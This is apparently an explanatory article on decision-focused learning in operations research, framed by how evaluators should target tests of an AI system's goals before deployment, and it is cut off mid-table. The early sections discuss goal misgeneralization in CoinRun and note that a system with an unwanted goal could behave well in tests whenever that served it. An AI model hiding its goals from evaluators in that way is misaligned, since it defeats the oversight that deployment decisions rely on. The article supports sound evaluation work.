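# Decision-Focused Learning and Where to Aim Tests of an AI System's Goals

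## What does it mean to judge an AI system's goals for a deployment decision?

Decision-focused learning is a method from operations research, the field that uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and hospital rosters. Planners ordinarily train a model to predict an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, as accurately as possible, and then choose the plan that fits the prediction. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to reduce the decision loss, which is how much worse the chosen plan turns out than the best plan would have been. Many prediction errors don't change the plan, so this training does little to correct them.

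People who test AI systems before release have a related problem. Their work informs a deployment decision, the choice among options such as releasing a system broadly, releasing it to a limited group of users, or holding it back. Among other things, they want to know what the system is trying to achieve, since a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in situations the tests left out. They can seldom settle that question completely, so they have to choose which doubts about the system's goals are worth testing.

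### Saying that a system has a goal

Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, this measure is a reward, a number that depends on what the system does, and the reward function is the rule that determines that number. Training produces behaviour, and saying that the resulting system has a goal is an interpretation of that behaviour.

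In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the practical view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal or belief to the extent that an observer can predict its actions by treating it as a rational agent with that goal or belief. Goals, beliefs and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of the three can make a fair guess at the third. Someone watching a dog can more or less assume its goals and infer its beliefs from its actions. But an observer of a language model knows neither its goals nor its beliefs, and several combinations of the two will fit the same transcript. Language models also take on roles readily, and a change in the prompt can change what a model appears to believe.

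Goals are still worth talking about, because trained systems can behave consistently in situations where nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find their way through mazes to an object of a certain colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a goal object for each stage. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object, and these scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairings, although training had not rewarded any such ranking. Features of the first-stage object still attracted agents after the second stage, so the agents were not simply going for the last object they had learned to reach. These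 are toy mazes, but an evaluator who knew only the final training objective would have missed part of what drove the agents.

It is harder to decide which goal to attribute to a system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. One version included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. The model might have a minor goal of collecting keys, or it might navigate imperfectly and be distracted by them. Arghal and colleagues point out that a lack of skill can look like a lack of interest in the goal, and that a system with an unwanted goal could behave well whenever that served it. They think the field has no established method for reliably attributing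 goals to such agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. This is a clear example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the training reward measured.

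The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates this failure from goal misspecification, where developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In CoinRun the developers rewarded the right thing, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) and found that an agent learned to fetch the coin from anywhere in the level after training with it spread over the last fifth.

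Even "go right" was a guess at first, because an agent heading for the end wall would have behaved the same way. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. "Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all began as goal hypotheses, which are possible accounts of what a system is trying to achieve that fit its behaviour so far.

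The same ambiguity can arise in more practical work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. If every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to report whether the code works or to report what the engineer would say. The two differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if two objectives make the same behaviour optimal throughout training, and the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform well there over the others, the method may produce a system that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

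### How far behaviour pins down a goal

Watching a system for longer helps only up to a point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of a reward function can be recovered from data such as demonstrations. Even with infinite data, several reward functions often fit equally well, so the true one is only partially identifiable. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. The ambiguity is a problem when reward functions agree in every situation observed so far but recommend different actions in a new one, as happened with the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

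Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects in deployment than in training, many common kinds of data leave the inferred reward almost unconstrained exactly where those effects differ. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on the state an action leads to. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show what is likely to happen.

An evaluator judging a machine's goals makes the same inference that a machine makes when it learns what people want. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes this approach to language models. It treats their outputs as demonstrations and infers a distribution over reward functions rather than a single best estimate.

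Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict how it will act, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that aims for the best average outcome and has learned the exact effects of two treatments. They construct two internal models of the world, either of which would have produced everything an observer has seen. For patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed, the AI would choose the first treatment under one model and the second under the other, even though its goal is the same.

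### Finding the goal, or finding out enough to choose

An evaluator in this position can try to find the system's true goal, or she can try to learn just enough to choose among the deployment options. In CoinRun, the permeable wall helped Langosco and colleagues work out what their agent had learned, which was their aim as researchers. Someone who only had to decide whether to use the agent in levels with coins in odd places could have skipped that experiment, because an agent that goes right and an agent that goes to the wall both run past the coin.

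Skalse and colleagues make the general point that one often does not need to identify a reward function uniquely, because all the functions that fit may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Their exact condition is that all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same final choice. The ambiguity then does no harm to that choice, however many such functions there are.

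The more modest aim is appealing because tests use computing time, which costs money, and take days out of a release schedule. They also require expert attention, which may well be the scarcest of the three. To learn why a language model did something, Smith and colleagues recommend placing it in closely related scenarios, changing what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its actions respond. Someone then has to interpret the differences, and the hours spent on one hypothesis about the model's goals are not available for another.

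### What a test is worth

Decision theory can put a number on the trade. The evaluator begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the test. The test result turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities she should hold afterwards. Each option has some payoff under each hypothesis, and its expected payoff is the average of those payoffs, weighted by the probabilities. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the result instead of before:

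value of information = expected best payoff after the test − best expected payoff before it

In symbols, with *a* for an option, *t* for a test result and *U* for the payoff:

VOI = Σₜ P(t) · maxₐ E[U(a) | t] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Before the test, she must commit to one option and accept its average payoff. Afterwards, she can choose the best option given the result, and the first term is the average payoff from those choices. The payoffs can be sums of money if she is neutral about risk. If she is not, analysts have used either the expected gain in utility or the highest price she should pay for the information, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains.

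If the same option is best whatever the result, the first term is that option's payoff averaged over all the results. This equals its expected payoff before the test, so the difference is zero. Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states the general rule that information has no value to someone who will not change her decision. Free information cannot leave her worse off, since she can ignore it. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, applies the rule to AI evaluations and asks for a clear framework for what firms should do with the results.

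A test result with zero value for that one choice may still be quite useful to a researcher or to whoever trains the next system. The formula also takes the prior and the payoffs as given, and for an AI system's goals both will be partly guesswork.

### The doctor's two thresholds

Doctors have had a rule of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, test first, or treat immediately. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the patient's probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. She should test only if the probability is between the two, and then use the result to decide whether to treat.

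Some invented numbers show how it works. Treating a sick patient gains 30 points, treating a healthy one loses 10, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without a test, treatment is worth it when the probability of disease exceeds 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Now add a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, at a cost of 1.5 points. The formulas in Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the two thresholds:

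lower = (0.3 × 10 + 1.5) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.9 × 30) = 4.5/30 = 15%

upper = (0.7 × 10 − 1.5) / (0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) = 5.5/10 = 55%

| Probability of disease before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% | 0 | Nothing |
| 12% | 29% | 2% | 0.6 | Nothing |
| 20% | 43% | 3% | 3.0 | Test |
| 50% | 75% | 13% | 2.0 | Test |
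| 80% | 92% | 36% | 0 | Treat |

Treating the patient with a 20% chance of being sick, without testing her, has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2. So without the test, the doctor does best by doing nothing, which has a payoff of 0. Of 100 such patients, 18 sick ones and 24 healthy ones test positive. Treating only those who test positive has an expected payoff of 0.18 × 30 − 0.24 × 10 = 3 points per patient, so the test is worth 3 points, twice its cost.

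For the patient at 5%, a positive result nearly triples the probability of disease. That is a lot to learn by any ordinary measure, but 14% is still below the 25% threshold, so the doctor doesn't treat whatever the result. At 80%, even a negative result leaves the probability at 36%, so she treats regardless. At 12%, a positive result would change her decision, but the average gain of 0.6 is less than the cost of the test. A chapter from the National Academies Press describes a similar case, in which an exercise test leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. According to the chapter, many physicians would not think that test worth doing for diagnosis.

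The test helps most, by 4.5 points, for a patient at exactly 25%, where a doctor without a test could go either way. If testing itself takes away some points, the range around 25% in which she should test gets narrower. If it takes away 3 points, she should test only between 20% and 40%, and if it takes away 4.5, testing has no net benefit for any patient.

An evaluator of AI systems has no clinical records to get such probabilities from, and she may have many more hypotheses to weigh than sick or healthy. Should she still do as the doctor does and focus her tests on the goal hypotheses that could change the deployment decision, and what will she miss if she does?

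## How does decision-focused learning work?

The doctor's threshold of 25% divides the probabilities of disease into two ranges, and a test helps her only if it can move a patient from one to the other. Planners in operations research face the same situation with many more options. Every morning, a delivery company may have to predict a travel time for every road and choose among thousands of routes.

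### Predict-then-optimize and the decision loss

Planners usually predict first and then choose a plan, a method researchers call predict-then-optimize. A program called a solver treats the predictions as correct and searches for the best plan. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, describe a routing problem that a company might solve several times a day. A model predicts travel times from the traffic, the weather and the time of day, and a solver then picks the routes. A common way to train the model is to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual travel times, which doesn't depend on the routes the solver picks.

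A few symbols make it possible to measure the decision instead:

- *x* is the information available in advance, such as the weather.
- *c* is the cost vector, a list of the true costs, with one entry for each road.
- *ĉ* = *f*(*x*) is the list of costs that the model *f* predicts.
- *w* is a decision, here a list with a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for each of the others, so that *c·w* adds up the costs along the route.
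- *S* is the set of decisions that the planner may choose from.
- *w\**(*c*) is the cheapest decision in *S* when the costs are *c*. If two decisions tie, a fixed rule picks one.

The planner does not know *c*, so she chooses *w\**(*ĉ*). The decision loss is then:

decision loss = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

The first term is the true cost of her choice, and the second is the true cost of the best choice, so the prediction matters only through the choice it leads to. Elmachtoub and Grigas call this quantity the SPO loss, after the initials of their paper's title, and many other researchers call it regret.

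Suppose there are only two routes. The planner knows the first costs 1. The second actually costs 0.9, but she has to rely on a prediction of its cost.

| Predicted cost of the second route | Prediction error | Route chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Second | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | Second | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.15 | First | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | First | 0.1 |

A prediction of 1.05 is off by only 0.15, but it makes the second route look more expensive than the first, so the planner pays 0.1 more than she had to. A prediction of 0.3 is off by 0.6, and its squared error is 16 times as large, but the planner still picks the cheaper route. Once a prediction is above 1, raising it further doesn't change her choice, so she pays the same with a prediction of 2 as with 1.05.

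A perfect prediction would give a perfect decision. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) proves that the decision loss can't exceed the size of the prediction error multiplied by the greatest distance between any two decisions in *S*. Small errors can therefore cause only a limited loss. But real models make some errors, and the measure used to train them affects where those errors occur.

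Liu illustrates this with another pair of routes, where the cost of one depends on travel conditions, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The cost follows a curve, but the model can only fit a straight line. The line that fits the data best makes the planner switch routes at about 4 instead of about 1, so it takes the wrong route whenever conditions are between those values. A line that fits the data much less well puts the switch in the right place.

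### Why only some errors change the decision

In the two-route example, each pair of costs is a point on a graph, with the first route's cost on one axis and the second's on the other. A diagonal line, where the costs are equal, separates the points where the first route is cheaper from those where the second is. The true costs (1, 0.9) and the prediction (1, 0.3) are on the same side of the line, while the prediction (1, 1.05) is just across it.

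Doubling both costs moves a point directly away from the origin and never takes it across the line. Mathematicians call a region with this property a cone. The same picture holds for linear problems in general, where the total cost is a sum of the kind *c·w* and the planner knows the constraints. The allowed decisions then form a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and at least one corner is always a best decision. Each corner *wⱼ* has its own cone:

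Nⱼ = {c : wⱼ has the lowest cost c·w of all the decisions in S}

Together the cones fill the space of cost vectors. They are the problem's decision regions, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. Two predictions in the same cone lead to the same decision, however far apart they are.

In a standard test problem, the task is to find the cheapest route from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner, travelling only north or east. The grid has 25 junctions and 40 stretches of road, so a cost vector has 40 entries. There are 70 possible routes, so the 40-dimensional space of cost vectors splits into 70 cones. If one route is much cheaper than the rest, the predictions for all 40 stretches can be fairly poor without moving the predicted vector into another cone.

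The margin of a prediction is its distance from the nearest border. The technical term is "distance to degeneracy", because a problem is called degenerate when it has more than one best solution, as it does on a border. Researchers also use the margin to choose which data to collect.

With linear costs, the planner only needs a good estimate of the average cost vector, given what she knows. In other problems, an average may not be enough. If a shopkeeper's stock costs her 2 per item to order and each lost sale costs her 10, then by Liu's formula she should order enough to cover demand on 80% of days, which may be well above average demand. In some problems with several products, no single predicted value for each product leads to the best order.

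### Why ordinary training gets stuck

The obvious way to train for decisions is to collect *n* past cases and look for the model with the lowest average decision loss:

minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ·w\*(f(xᵢ)) − cᵢ·w\*(cᵢ)]

Programmers train most modern models by gradient descent. An algorithm works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the model's internal numbers, which is the gradient, and then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the decision loss, the gradient is a product of three factors. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers, then:

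d(loss)/dθ = d(loss)/dw\* × dw\*/dĉ × dĉ/dθ

The problem is the middle factor, which measures how the best decision responds to a tiny change in the predicted costs. Inside a cone the decision doesn't change, so this factor and the whole product are zero. At a border the decision jumps, and the derivative does not exist. The decision loss therefore consists of flat steps with jumps between them, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

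In the two-route example, lowering the prediction from 1.05 to 1.04 leaves the planner on the first route with a loss of 0.1. The gradient is zero there, just as it is at 0.3, where the choice is already right. The algorithm therefore gets no indication that a slightly larger reduction would correct the planner's choice. Squared error has a useful gradient at 1.05, so training on it would lower the prediction, but it would also raise a prediction of 0.3 towards 0.9. With a simple model, that correction may make predictions less accurate in cases where the choice is close.

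Calculating the decision loss is also difficult in practice, because the computer has to solve the planner's problem for every training case on every pass through the data.

### Replacing the loss

Two groups published ways to deal with the flat gradient in 2017. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the decision loss with a similar function that has useful gradients. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, kept the planner's real objective and worked out how to differentiate through the solver. They trace the idea back almost 20 years to Bengio, who trained a neural network to predict financial prices by adjusting it according to the returns of a trading strategy that used its predictions.

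Elmachtoub and Grigas call their replacement the SPO+ loss:

SPO+ loss = max over w in S of [(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c)

The SPO+ loss is never smaller than the decision loss. If we replace the maximum in the square brackets with the value at the planner's actual choice, *w\**(*ĉ*), the formula becomes the decision loss plus twice the difference *ĉ·w\**(*c*) − *ĉ·w\**(*ĉ*). This difference can't be negative, because *w\**(*ĉ*) has the lowest total cost under the predicted costs, and taking the maximum instead can't make the total smaller. The SPO+ loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the prediction, so gradient methods can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall.

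For the two routes, with *p* as the predicted cost of the second, the formula simplifies to:

SPO+ loss = max(0, 2p − 1.9)

The SPO+ loss is zero up to a prediction of 0.95 and then rises steadily. At 0.3 the loss is zero, so training leaves the prediction alone. At 1.05 the loss is 0.2 and rises with the prediction, so training will correctly lower the prediction. Between 0.95 and 1 the planner would choose the right route, but only just, and training still lowers the prediction to move it further from 1, where the planner's choice changes.

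To find the direction of each update, the algorithm solves the planner's problem with the costs 2*ĉ* − *c*, which doubles the prediction's error. With a prediction of 1.05, these costs are 1 and 1.2, so the solution is the first route. Training then lowers the predicted cost of the route that was actually best and, if the model predicts both costs, raises the predicted cost of the other.

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is consistent, meaning that the predictor that minimizes it also minimizes the average decision loss. The proof assumes that the distribution of the cost vector is fully known, and that it is continuous and symmetric about its mean, like a normal distribution. Travel times on a road that usually takes ten minutes and occasionally takes an hour are not symmetric in this way. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*,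 extended the theory to finite data. They derived bounds under which a model with near-minimal SPO+ loss also has near-minimal decision loss.

### Smoothing the solver

Another remedy is to change the planner's problem during training so that the best decision moves gradually. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a version in which the solver minimizes the predicted cost plus a small penalty:

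minimize over w in S: ĉ·w + μ‖w‖²

Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of *w*, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours mixtures. With two routes, the solver can now send part of the traffic along each one, and the share on the second route is:

share = 1/2 + (1 − p)/(4μ), kept between 0 and 1

With μ = 0.1, a prediction of 1.05 sends 37.5% of the traffic along the second route, and the average loss is 0.1 × 62.5%, or 0.0625. If the prediction falls to 1.04, the share rises to 40% and the loss falls to 0.06. The gradient is now useful because a small improvement in the prediction produces a small improvement in the decision. After training, the planner removes the penalty and goes back to choosing a single route.

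The penalty's strength, μ, has to suit the problem. With μ = 0.1, all the traffic takes one route whenever the prediction is below 0.8 or above 1.2, and the gradient is zero again. A larger μ widens the range of predictions that give a nonzero gradient, but the model then trains on a problem that is less like the real one.

To compute the gradient, we start from the conditions that any best solution of the smoothed problem must satisfy. Differentiating these conditions gives linear equations for how the solution changes with the predicted costs. Donti and colleagues applied this method to decisions that account for a range of possible outcomes. In one experiment, they scheduled electricity generation against uncertain demand, with penalties for producing too much or too little, and their method did 38.6% better than a model trained for accuracy.

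Related methods smooth the problem with random noise. They add noise to the predicted costs many times, solve the problem each time and average the solutions. A prediction of 1.05 will then sometimes fall below 1, and more often as the underlying prediction improves. These methods work with any solver because they use only its solutions, but too little noise makes the gradient estimates unstable.

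Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, found a simpler way to calculate the gradient for smooth problems. They proved that the gradient equals the ordinary prediction error with the parts that cannot affect the decision removed and the rest rescaled. The result holds as long as the same constraints remain binding.

In the two-route example, the prediction (1, 1.05) differs from the true costs (1, 0.9) by (0, 0.15). That error is the sum of (0.075, 0.075), which raises both predicted costs equally, and (−0.075, 0.075), which lowers the first and raises the second. Only the second component can affect the choice of route, so the method, called PEAR, discards the first. For linear problems, Lee and colleagues first add a quadratic penalty like the one above, and they can restore some of the discarded error when the remaining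 signal is weak.

### Training without a solver

Most of these methods have to call a solver throughout training. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) avoids this by using two facts about linear problems. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number does not change the decision, so only the direction of the predicted cost vector matters. Scaling all the true costs scales the loss from a wrong decision by the same factor, so mistakes matter more when costs are high.

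Their method divides each true cost vector by its length, which leaves only its direction. It then measures the squared error of the prediction against that direction and weights the result by the original length:

WISE loss = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

If both routes take ten times as long on a snowy morning, the prediction target is the same as on an ordinary morning, but the case counts ten times as much in the loss. The computer can calculate this loss without solving an optimization problem.

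Wan and Liu prove that this loss is also consistent. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, the best prediction points in the same direction as the average cost vector, and so leads to the same decision. Unlike the guarantee for SPO+, this one does not require symmetric costs. But ordinary squared error is also consistent in this sense, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer the new loss. The formula also doesn't include which options exist, so it cannot concentrate accuracy near a particular border, as SPO+ can.

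In experiments with shortest paths, the method trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods used for comparison. It made better decisions than those methods when a linear model suited the data, and was still competitive when a linear model did not. In a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within given limits, its advantage was clearest with small training sets.

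All of these methods train a model to reduce the average decision loss, but a model with a low average loss can still occasionally lead to a very bad decision. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) therefore proposes training the model to minimize the conditional value at risk of the regret, which is the average regret over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

### How much it improves decisions

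Mandi and colleagues compared 11 training methods, including plain prediction, on seven problems. They tuned each method separately and ran it ten times. No method was best on every problem, but SPO+ did well most consistently.

In the grid problem with 70 routes, the researchers could control how badly the model suited the data. They generated each road's cost by raising a weighted sum of the features to some power, called the degree, and adding noise. The predictor was always linear, so it could represent the true relationship at degree 1 but was misspecified at higher degrees. Plain prediction made the best decisions at degree 1 and tied with SPO+ at degree 2. From degree 4 upwards, decision-focused methods had the lowest loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas had found the same pattern. In their experiments, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest, a much more flexible model,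 on highly nonlinear data.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with 1,000 training cases and no noise in the main comparison. The figures below show decision loss as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction (squared error) | 0.14 | 1.97 | 6.56 | 15.43 |
| SPO+ | 0.12 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 4.40 |
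| Random noise (PFYL) | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2.44 | 5.24 |
| Interpolation between decisions (DBB) | 0.51 | 2.13 | 7.00 | 14.83 |
| Comparison with neighbouring corners (LAVA) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 6.19 |
| PEAR | 0.10 | 0.77 | 2.14 | 4.25 |

At degree 2 the choice of method hardly matters, since every method's routes are within about half a percent of the best. At degree 8 plain prediction leads to routes 15% worse than the best, and the better decision-focused methods cut this to between 4% and 6%. The gap between SPO+ and PEAR is smaller than the variation between runs. Decision-focused training does not always lead to better decisions. DBB, which fills in the jumps between decisions with straight lines, did about as badly as plain prediction at degree 8 and worse at the other degrees.

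In a knapsack problem with 100 items, the loss at degree 8 was 2.29% for plain prediction, 0.76% for SPO+ and 0.44% for PEAR. The improvement was proportionally smaller with real share prices. Lee and colleagues built portfolios from large American companies from 2010 to 2024, and PEAR reduced the loss from 90.8% to 85.4%. Results varied by about seven percentage points between runs, and both portfolios were still far from the best possible one.

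The benefit of decision-focused learning also varied widely across the problems in Mandi and colleagues' benchmark. In one problem, the task was to find the easiest path across maps from the video game *Warcraft II*, using a neural network that predicted from an image how hard each tile was to cross. Every decision-focused method did better than training only for prediction accuracy, and the advantage was larger on larger maps. With more tiles, prediction errors of the same size are more likely to change some part of the path.

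On portfolio choice, however, plain prediction did very well. SPO+ improved on it only slightly, and only above degree 1, while four other decision-focused methods did worse. Those four were developed on problems with linear constraints, but the portfolio problem has a quadratic limit on risk. In a problem about scheduling jobs when electricity prices vary, two methods that learn to rank possible schedules did worse than plain prediction. So did methods that smoothed a simplified version of the problem, possibly because that version allowed fractions of a job and its solutions were too different from real schedules. On a task of matching scientific articles, every method had a loss above 80%.

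Training was also much slower. In the scheduling problem, four of the main methods, including SPO+, took almost 100 times as long as plain prediction. Methods that stored old solutions and called the solver for only 5% of cases were considerably faster. For large problems, *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (2026) splits the planner's problem into smaller ones. Its models made better decisions than those trained with CaVE, a rival method, although CaVE trained faster.

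Small datasets cause trouble too. Mandi and colleagues mention a delivery study with fewer than 200 training cases that found no benefit from training for decisions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, point out that with limited data the predictions can also drift far from real values, because predicted travel times of 10 and 9 minutes lead to the same choice as 100 and 90. A planner can't use such predictions to tell customers when their parcels will arrive.

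Yang and colleagues keep a model trained for accuracy and add a layer that can change each prediction by at most a set percentage. Another compromise is to train on both prediction loss and decision loss. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines their gradients, which gave the lowest decision loss in four of five test settings.

A model trained for one decision may also do poorly when the planner faces another. Lee and colleagues took models trained at degree 8 and swapped the start and the destination on the grid. The road costs followed the same pattern as before, but the earlier decision-focused methods did much worse on the new routes. PEAR was more robust than those methods, and plain prediction was the most robust. Plain prediction was also the most robust when investors could suddenly bet on shares falling, but not when the knapsack became smaller. Lee and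 colleagues suspect that the decision-focused models had memorized good routes for the original journey, whereas training on squared error had given every road equal weight.

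## When does accurate prediction beat training for the decision?

In the grid benchmark, plain prediction led to the best routes when the linear model could represent the true costs. Theory suggests this is to be expected when the set of models contains the true one. Training for accuracy can then reach good decisions with much less data, because training on the decision loss ignores much of the information in the data.

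### Two ways to fit the same model

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares accurate prediction with training for the decision in problems with linear costs. A planner has *n* past cases, each with its features and its full list of costs, and a set *F* of models to choose from. She can pick the model that predicts the costs with the smallest squared error and then use its predictions to optimize, or she can pick the model whose decisions would have had the lowest total cost in those cases.

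Hu and colleagues assumed that *F* is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true relationship between features and average costs, and they limited how complex its models can be. Under these assumptions, the average decision loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with either method, up to logarithmic factors. Four times as much data roughly halves the bound for both methods, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either one.

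But this bound has to cover problems in which almost every case is a near tie, and most real problems are not like that. Let Δ(*x*) be the gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best for a case with features *x*. Hu and colleagues added a condition on how often this gap is small:

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ δ) ≤ (constant × δ)^α for every δ > 0

With α = 0 the condition rules nothing out. With α = 1, the share of cases within δ of a tie is at most proportional to δ, which is typical when the features vary smoothly. A larger α means fewer close calls. The bounds now separate:

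| α | Plain prediction | Decision-focused training | Reduction in the bounds with 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 10-fold for both |
| 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 100-fold and 22-fold |
| 2 | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) | 1,000-fold and 32-fold |

The general rates are n^(−(1+α)/2) for plain prediction and n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision-focused training. Plain prediction reaches its faster rate only if its errors are small in nearly every case, not only on average. Hu and colleagues showed that the slower rate is the best any method can guarantee when the only assumption is that the best decision rule is among those *F* can produce.

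### What the decision loss throws away

A small example from the same paper shows where the difference comes from. A single feature *x* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the unknown cost *c* is *x* plus random noise. The planner chooses a number *w* between −1 and 1 to minimize *c·w*, so she should choose −1 when *x* is positive and 1 when it is negative. She knows that the average cost at a given *x* is *x* − θ, but not that θ is zero. If her estimate of θ is off by *d*, she switches decisions at the wrong value of *x*, and her average loss compared with the best decisions is *d*²/2.

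With plain prediction, every case helps her estimate θ. A case with a cost of 0.8 at *x* = 0.9 suggests that θ is about 0.1, and it is as informative as a case right beside the threshold. She averages *x* − *c* over all the cases, and her expected loss is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the noise.

With decision-focused training, she compares thresholds by the total cost of the decisions they would have led to. Thresholds of −0.1 and 0.1 lead to different decisions only for cases between those two points, so only about a tenth of the data can help her choose between them. Two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring cases have the same total cost. If there were no noise, she could find θ from a single case by fitting the costs, but comparing decisions would only narrow it down to a gap between two cases.

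Hu and colleagues simulated this problem 500 times at each of several sample sizes n, from 32 to 2,048. The loss fell as n^(−1.02) with plain prediction and as n^(−0.669) with decision-focused training, close to the predicted exponents of −1 and −2/3.

Liu gives the same explanation in general terms. Turning costs into decisions, and decisions into totals, filters out much of the information in the data. This helps when the model is wrong, because it keeps training focused on decision quality, but it slows learning when the model is right.

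### The whole distribution of losses

These results are about linear costs and average losses. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for smooth nonlinear problems. Its comparison includes a method that uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost in past data.

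If the model is well-specified and there is plenty of data, plain prediction does best, decision-focused training comes second and the model-free method comes last. This ordering is one of stochastic dominance, meaning that for any size of loss, plain prediction is no more likely than the other methods to exceed it. So a planner can't justify decision-focused training here by saying that she cares more about rare large losses than about the average.

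The reason is that near the best decision, the loss depends on the squared errors in the model's parameters. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, gives the smallest such errors in large samples.

The shopkeeper from the earlier example should order enough to cover demand on 80% of days. Suppose she knows that demand is normally distributed and knows its spread, but not its average. With plain prediction, she estimates the average from all her records and adds 0.84 standard deviations. With decision-focused training, she picks the quantity that would have been cheapest over past days, which is roughly the level that demand stayed below on 80% of them. In large samples, the second estimate has about twice the variance of the first, so her average loss is about twice as high.

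The ordering reverses if the model is misspecified. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that the loss from plain prediction then settles at a level that more data cannot reduce. The loss from decision-focused training settles at the lowest level any model in the set can reach, which is never higher than the level for plain prediction, and the loss from the model-free method goes to zero. But the model-free method is rarely an option in problems like routing, where the best decision changes with the features and has to satisfy constraints.

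### A straight line through a curve

A variant of Liu's example, with invented numbers, shows how a misspecified model goes wrong. One route always takes 16 minutes. The other takes *x*² minutes, where *x* measures travel conditions and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8. The planner should take the second route whenever *x* is below 4, but she can only fit a straight line to that route's travel times.

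| Line | Average squared error | Switches routes at | Average decision loss |
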